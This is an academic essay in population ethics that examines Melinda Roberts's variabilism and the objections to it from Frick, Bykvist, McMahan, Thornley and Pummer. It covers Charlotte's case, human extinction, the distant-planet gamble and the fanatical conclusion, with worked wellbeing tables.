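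Frick's argument shows why Roberts cannot simply make the comparison between A and B independent of what agents can bring about. If she did, C would make A better than B even if nobody could bring C about. By the same reasoning, an imagined life at 20 would make A better than C, a life at 40 would make A better than the life at 20, and so on. Having no child would then be better than having a child, however happy the child. Roberts avoids this because only accessible outcomes matter on her view. Frick also lets the available alternatives affect how two outcomes compare, and openly rejects the principle that they can't.

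Roberts thinks she can keep a version of the principle. She distinguishes an outcome from a distribution, which is a list of who exists and how well off they are. An outcome includes everything about how the future goes, including what agents are able to do. According to her accessibility axiom, if one outcome is accessible from another, it is necessarily so. So when C is not available, the couple are choosing a different outcome, B*, which has the same distribution as B. Roberts can then say without contradiction that B is worse than A and that B* is not.

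This removes the inconsistency, but it means that B* is better than B, although the same people exist in both and are equally well off. If the couple acquire the power to give Charlotte 10 and don't use it, the outcome is worse than if they had never had that power, even though it is worse for nobody. In *Modal Ethics*, Roberts (2017) limits such effects to alternatives that agents could actually bring about. If the only way to save a child's life is to sacrifice a leg, the possibility that magic might have saved the leg too doesn't make the outcome worse.

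### Adjusted wellbeing and Charles

Roberts had long been sceptical of adding up wellbeing across people, but by 2017 she thought that some form of it might be needed to keep the ranking transitive. In *The Existence Puzzles*, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's adjusted wellbeing, which measures what each person's existence contributes to the outcome rather than how good it is for the person. Charlotte contributes zero in A, where she never exists, and zero in C, where she has as much wellbeing as she could have. In B she contributes −n, for some natural number n. A and C therefore rank equally, and B ranks below them.

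Bykvist objects by adding another child, Charles, to A. Charles exists only if the couple choose A, and his life is miserable, at a level of −m, where m is smaller than n.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte's wellbeing | 0 (never exists) | 5 | 10 |
| Charlotte's adjusted wellbeing | 0 | −n | 0 |
| Charles's wellbeing | −m | 0 (never exists) | 0 (never exists) |
| Value of the outcome | −m | −n | 0 |

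If Charles's misery is simply added in, A now ranks above B, so it is better to create a child who suffers than a child who is happy but could have been happier. Bykvist finds this unreasonable. C still ranks first, so the couple ought to choose C and have no excuse for creating Charles. But a theory that ranks outcomes must also rank those that agents ought not to choose, which matters if the couple refuse to choose C. It is also odd that A ranks above B only because C is available. Without C, Charlotte would bear no loss in B, and B would rank above A.

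Bykvist suspects that Roberts would adjust Charles's score too, perhaps with a priority principle that she mentions but does not spell out. Multiplying his misery by a fixed number would not solve the problem. If it counted a hundred times, the problem would return whenever m was less than a hundredth of n. Roberts could hold that no loss in a happy life can outweigh a miserable life, but then preventing one very slightly miserable life would take precedence over preventing enormous losses to any number of happy people. She could instead cap how much a happy life can subtract from an outcome, but the cap would have to be low enough that even a mildly miserable life subtracted more.

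Bykvist also questions the restriction to accessible outcomes. He imagines two worlds containing only animals that cannot act as agents, one where they all live in bliss and one where they all suffer horribly. Nobody could bring about either world, but the blissful one is still better, and it is fitting to favour it. On Roberts's definition, however, the suffering animals bear no losses, because no agent could have prevented their suffering. She can't reply that animals fall outside her theory, since she counts many of them as people. She could let suffering make a world worse even when nobody could have prevented it, but then the value of an outcome would no longer depend only on losses.

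The restriction is harmless for deciding what to do, since nobody can choose an inaccessible outcome. But Roberts has wanted more than a guide to choice. She compares B with B*, although no couple could choose between them, and in 2017 she wrote of "the great betterness ranking of all possible worlds, fantastical or not". Such a ranking must place Bykvist's blissful world above the horrible one, which is impossible using principles that compare only accessible outcomes.

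## Human extinction and the value of a long future

Agents could cause or prevent human extinction, so Roberts can rank it despite her restriction to accessible outcomes. Under variabilism, how bad extinction is depends on how it happens. If a war kills everyone alive, each victim loses the rest of a life, and those losses count in full. The happy people who would have been born later add nothing to the badness of the outcome. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion living people would therefore be worse than one that spared ten thousand, but only by about ten thousand deaths, even if the survivors' descendants would have flourished for millions of years. If everyone simply stopped having children and was no worse off for it, no loss would count at all.

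The far future still matters on this view, because variabilists discard only the losses of people who never exist. If there will be people in the year 3000, anything we do that leaves them worse off than they could have been counts in full. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, defines general longtermism as the view that moral assessment must take account of even very distant consequences. A variabilist can accept that view, but cannot accept that we have a reason to ensure that people exist in the year 3000 for their sake.

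Roberts prefers a longtermism with this restriction. In her *Utilitas* article *Two Dogmas of Population Ethics*, she disputes two arguments that William MacAskill endorses for an unrestricted version, on which adding happy people is itself valuable. She argues that both rest on principles that many philosophers accept only because they assume, but have not shown, that Narveson's neutrality is mistaken.

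### Restricted neutrality

Suppose that everyone now alive will have a wellbeing of 10 whether or not humanity survives, and that survival would add a great many people who would also have 10. Antinatalists think that survival would be worse, a view Roberts finds "highly implausible". Pronatalists think that extinction would be worse. Roberts thinks that the two outcomes are equally good, provided that none of the added people would be better off in another accessible outcome. She calls this position restricted neutrality.

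The proviso comes from Broome's argument about Charlotte. In discussing that argument, Roberts concluded that a good life for Charlotte makes the outcome worse than childlessness if her parents could have given her a better one. The same reasoning applies to a whole population. If the best accessible future for all the added people ties with extinction, then a future with the same people, in which some do less well and nobody does better, ranks below extinction. The proviso is hard to satisfy because any real future will be worse for somebody than it could have been.

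Roberts admits that the condition is very stringent, and suggests relaxing it by ignoring better alternatives that are morally impermissible. That would help if agents could have improved the added people's lives only by wronging someone else, but not if they were merely careless. Both versions are sufficient conditions for survival to be at least as good as extinction, so a future that doesn't meet them isn't automatically worse. But if Roberts scores everyone as she scores Charlotte, each added person whose life is less good than it could have been subtracts from the future's value. A long, happy but imperfect future would then rank below extinction unless it also benefited people who exist anyway, which is uncomfortably close to the antinatalism she rejects.

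### The premise that McMahan needs

Roberts wrote her 2025 draft as a reply to McMahan's paper *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation*. McMahan holds that extinction would be "the worst of all practically possible events, or outcomes". He begins from Jonathan Glover's case of a pill that gives everyone alive the best life they could have but makes them all infertile. If it would be bad if everyone took the pill, the reason can't be its effect on existing people, since they all gain. McMahan infers that the explanation must refer to the people who could have had good lives but never will.

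Roberts accepts three premises that she finds in his explanation:

1. Merely possible people matter for their own sakes, not just as contributors to a total.
2. They matter even though they never exist in the actual outcome, or in whichever outcome we are evaluating.
3. Coming into existence with a good life benefits the person who has it.

She and McMahan understand the third premise differently, since he thinks existing can be good for a person but not better for them than never existing. She doesn't think this difference affects the argument.

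Roberts objects that the three premises do not imply that extinction is bad. They establish that possible people matter, but not that everything those people miss out on matters. McMahan needs a fourth premise, that a loss has roughly the same significance whether or not the person who suffers it exists in the outcome where they suffer it. Variabilism is consistent with the first three premises but not the fourth, so McMahan cannot assume the fourth without begging the question.

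He has an argument for it, which Roberts calls the parity argument. Almost everyone agrees that a miserable child's prospects give us a reason not to create that child, even though the child will never exist if we act on the reason. The happy child matters just as much and has just as much at stake, so its prospects should likewise give us a reason to create it. Roberts replies that the two cases are alike in many ways but not all, because the miserable child exists in the outcome where it does worse, while the happy child does worse only in the outcome where it never exists.

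This shows that McMahan hasn't refuted variabilism by pointing to the miserable child. It does not show that he is wrong about extinction, and Roberts claims only that his explanation is incomplete. But she also attributes to him a stronger fourth premise than he needs. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill*, McMahan (2024) ranks four reasons from weakest to strongest: to benefit someone by creating them, to give an equal benefit to someone who exists anyway, not to create someone whose life contains an equal harm, and not to inflict that harm on someone who exists anyway. So he doesn't think that existential losses count about as much as ordinary ones. He and Roberts disagree about whether they count at all, because if they do, and if they add up across people, a long enough future will make extinction terrible.

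### The distant planet

McMahan's other argument is harder for Roberts to answer. In it, we can populate a distant planet with an enormous number of people. It is statistically certain that most will have good lives (at 10 in Roberts's version) and that a much smaller number will have bad ones (at −10). Under the asymmetry, the misery counts against settling the planet but the happiness doesn't count in favor, so it seems we must leave it empty. McMahan thinks we ought to settle it. Roberts doesn't go that far, but she agrees it is hard to believe that we are forbidden to settle it.

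Roberts denies that the asymmetry leads to an argument for extinction. Before we choose, each possible settler has a small chance of misery and a much larger chance of a very good life. The gamble is permissible because it is good for every settler, so one person's happiness doesn't have to compensate for another's misery.

Roberts supports this with a case about your own child, who exists whatever you do. If you do nothing, the child's lifetime wellbeing will be zero. You could instead do something that would very probably raise it far above zero but might leave it far below zero. Taking the risk seems permissible, even if things then go badly.

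The comparison conceals a difference that is central to variabilism. Suppose that in each case the chance of 10 is nine in ten and the chance of −10 is one in ten, and that every possible settler will exist if we settle the planet. The expected wellbeing from gambling is then 8 for your child and 8 for each settler, compared with zero otherwise. But the losses that count are not the same:

| | Gamble goes well | Gamble goes badly | No gamble | Expected counting loss with gamble | Counting loss without gamble |
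|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your child | 10 | −10 | 0 (exists) | 2 | 10 |
| Possible settler | 10 | −10 | 0 (never exists) | 2 | 0 |

Gambling reduces your child's expected loss from 10 to 2. For the settler, the gamble raises the expected loss that counts from zero to 2, because what the settler misses by never existing is merely existential. If Roberts applied her rule about losses to each settler's prospects, she would have to condemn settlement. She relies on expected wellbeing instead, and treats a good gamble as one way for an act to be permissible. Leaving someone out of existence is another, which is why she thinks we needn't settle the planet even if we ought to gamble for our own child.

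This is consistent, and Roberts probably needs something like it for ordinary parents, who always run some risk of having a miserable child. But it means that a possible person's happiness can justify creating them despite some risk that they will be miserable, yet give no reason to create them. McMahan's puzzle about why happiness should cancel suffering within a life but otherwise not count also arises for a person's prospects.

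Her argument also requires that each possible settler could end up in either group. Suppose we are sending frozen embryos, and the misery comes from an untreatable genetic condition. If nobody knows which embryos have the condition, each has good prospects as far as anyone can tell. If the affected embryos are labeled but we can't remove them from the shipment, settlement offers those people nothing but misery, so it is no longer a good gamble for everyone. Roberts could reasonably say that it is worse to condemn people we can identify. But even without labels, we know that some people will have the condition and that all of them will be miserable. Whether everyone has good prospects then depends on whether we pick people out by their embryos or by their genes, and Roberts gives no rule for choosing.

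### A permissible act with a worse outcome

Although Roberts permits settlement, she ranks the settled planet below the empty one. The Pareto reduction principle gives this result because settlement is worse for the miserable settlers and better for nobody who exists without it. The number of happy settlers makes no difference, so a planet with a trillion happy people and one miserable person would still rank below an empty one.

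This seems to conflict with what Bykvist calls Roberts's connection thesis, that how outcomes compare is closely connected to how we should evaluate the acts that lead to them. Roberts answers that the connection often fails when probabilities are involved. If you gamble on your child's behalf and lose, the outcome is worse than if you had done nothing, but you may still have acted permissibly.

Risk doesn't explain the distant planet so easily. When you gamble for your child, you have good reason to expect the better outcome, but when we settle the planet, we are practically certain to bring about an outcome that Roberts ranks as worse, and uncertain only about who will be miserable. If a million existing children faced the same gamble, about 900,000 would gain and 100,000 would lose, and most people would expect the result to be better overall. On the planet, the gains don't improve the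 ranking. The connection fails there because Roberts discards existential losses when she ranks outcomes but counts the prospect of happiness when she evaluates the act.

Humanity's future will surely include some miserable lives. McMahan warns that if good lives can't offset bad ones, the balance of reasons may favour extinction. Roberts can deny that we ought to choose extinction. But if humanity's survival made no difference to anyone who would exist either way, she would have to accept that extinction was the better outcome.

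### When survival has a cost

In Bykvist's own extinction case, the outcomes are certain. If humanity continued, every future human would live in bliss, but one living person, Grumpy, would be very slightly worse off than if humanity went painlessly extinct. Nobody else alive would be affected. Everyone who exists in the extinction outcome also exists in the survival outcome, which is worse for Grumpy and better for none of them. By Pareto reduction, extinction is better, and because the outcomes are certain, the connection thesis makes it required. Bykvist points out that this conflicts with widely shared intuitions, which Roberts wants to accommodate as far as possible.

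Glover's pill leads to the same conclusion. Roberts gives existing people a wellbeing level of 8 if they remain fertile and 10 if they all take the pill. If they remain fertile, a great many descendants will also exist, each with a level of 10. Remaining fertile is worse for everyone alive and better for nobody who would exist if they took the pill, so Pareto reduction implies that taking the pill is better and that people ought to take it. Roberts does not draw this conclusion in her draft, where she says only that she isn't trying to explain why the pill would make things worse. She doubts that we can imagine the case properly, since people without children to raise or enjoy would hardly be better off. That is a good reason to distrust our reactions to the pill, but it is less helpful with Grumpy, whose loss is tiny and whose neighbours lose nothing.

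Roberts can't simply drop Pareto reduction, because she needs it to explain why creating a miserable child is worse. She could limit it to losses that the added people themselves bear. Creating a miserable child would still be worse, but Grumpy's slight loss would no longer settle whether humanity should continue. This would move her towards what Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, calls a soft view, on which good enough new lives can make it permissible to harm existing people but never make it obligatory. Hard views rule out such harm however good the new lives are. A soft view seems much closer to what people think about families, since parents may accept some loss to an older child in order to have another. But it lets one person's happiness justify another person's loss, which Roberts avoids even in the distant planet case.

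Roberts resists the claim that extinction is the worst outcome because preventing it would then presumably be worth great sacrifices, including sacrifices by people who gain nothing. She asks whether she could permissibly have had a third child if this made life much worse for her other two. When probabilities are taken into account, she fears what she calls the fanatical conclusion, that it could be permissible, or even obligatory, to reduce everyone's wellbeing radically for the tiniest chance that humanity survives forever.

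Thornley describes a similar case with numbers. Eight billion people are on course to live wonderful lives, after which humanity will die out. They can slightly raise the probability of a future with a hundred quadrillion wonderful lives by making their own lives barely worth living. Someone who maximises expected total wellbeing must demand this sacrifice even if it raises that probability by only eight in ten million. On hard views, the sacrifice is wrong even if it guarantees the long future.

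However, Roberts's worry doesn't wholly depend on valuing added lives. Suppose that a hundred quadrillion people will exist whatever we do, and that our sacrifice has a tiny chance of making all their lives much better. Variabilism gives full weight to losses people suffer in worlds where they exist, so a variabilist who maximised expected value would face nearly the same demand. Roberts leaves open whether to reject standard expected value theory. If she can escape the demand by rejecting that theory, so can people who think that extinction is bad because of the lives it prevents.

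### Giving existential losses some weight

One compromise is to give existential losses less weight than ordinary ones, as the two-tier view does. This deals easily with Grumpy, and it explains why a couple may put their own modest interests before those of a possible child. Roberts rejects it because she thinks that no number of existential losses can outweigh an ordinary one.

For human extinction, the discount makes little difference. If an existential loss had a thousandth of the weight of an ordinary one, Thornley's hundred quadrillion future lives would still count as much as a hundred trillion ordinary ones, more than ten thousand times the number of people alive today. So the compromise supports McMahan's judgment about extinction but does little to protect people alive now from extreme demands. To protect them, its defenders would have to cap the total weight of existential losses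 or limit how much we may demand of anyone.

McMahan raises a different difficulty, a dilemma that Roberts quotes from the end of his paper on extinction. If the reason to create a well-off person is weak, then the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe, and so is the reason to create a better-off child instead of a less well-off one. If the reason is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept. Large numbers ease the problem about extinction, since a reason too weak to bind any couple could become very strong when multiplied by trillions of lives. They don't ease the problem about choosing between two possible children, because that choice creates only one life.

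McMahan acknowledges other problems with his view. Most people think we have a stronger reason to create a better-off child instead of a less well-off one than to create a child at all. His view implies the opposite, because having no child forgoes all the good of a life, while having the less well-off child forgoes only part of it. And because he gives more weight to the bad things in a new life than to the good, there might be a reason not to create someone whose life would be only just worth living. Creating enough such people could then be worse than creating one person whose life is miserable. McMahan thinks he can resist this last implication, and still finds his view the most plausible one available.

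### Arguments against person-affecting views in general

Many critics of person-affecting views attack the claim that existing can't be better or worse for anyone than never existing. In *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, Pummer imagines something that exists for one second and has just enough of whatever property makes a thing a person. Its destruction deprives it of eighty good years, so its death is very bad for it. If it had had very slightly less of the property, it would never have been a person. If never existing can't be worse for anyone, then a tiny physical difference separates a huge misfortune from none at all, and the gap grows without limit as the lost life gets longer. Pummer concludes that never existing can be worse for someone.

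Roberts already agrees, and Pummer notes that she is an exception. But the argument also raises a problem for her, because she thinks that both losses are equally bad for those who suffer them, yet counts one in full and the other not at all. On her account, a person begins to exist with their first thought. A disaster that painlessly killed a million fetuses just after that point would impose a million enormous losses that count, while the same disaster a moment earlier would impose none that count. McMahan can reduce this difference, because he thinks that death is only a slight misfortune for a being with almost no psychological connection to its future self. Roberts can't do this while she counts the loss of the whole future life.

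Roberts accepts comparisons with nonexistence, but Thornley still classifies variabilism as person-affecting because it makes the importance of someone's wellbeing depend on whether they exist in a given outcome. Thornley's main argument, which uses cases where one person divides into two, therefore applies to variabilism too. Thornley argues that person-affecting views either face versions of the problems that make impersonal theories unattractive, such as demands for great sacrifices, or turn out not to be very person-affecting.

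A shorter argument of Thornley's applies more directly to Roberts. If what we ought to do depends on who exists in which outcome, it can depend on whether someone in one outcome is the same person as someone in another. Some philosophers, following Parfit, think such questions can be empty, with no answer to discover and only a convention to adopt, and an empty question seems a poor basis for an obligation. Thornley has some sympathy for this argument but doesn't rely on it, and Roberts could reply that identity is clear in most of the cases we face. But her treatment of Luc's pill and of depletion requires that the same people could have existed under quite different circumstances, so she needs to be careful about what makes them the same people.
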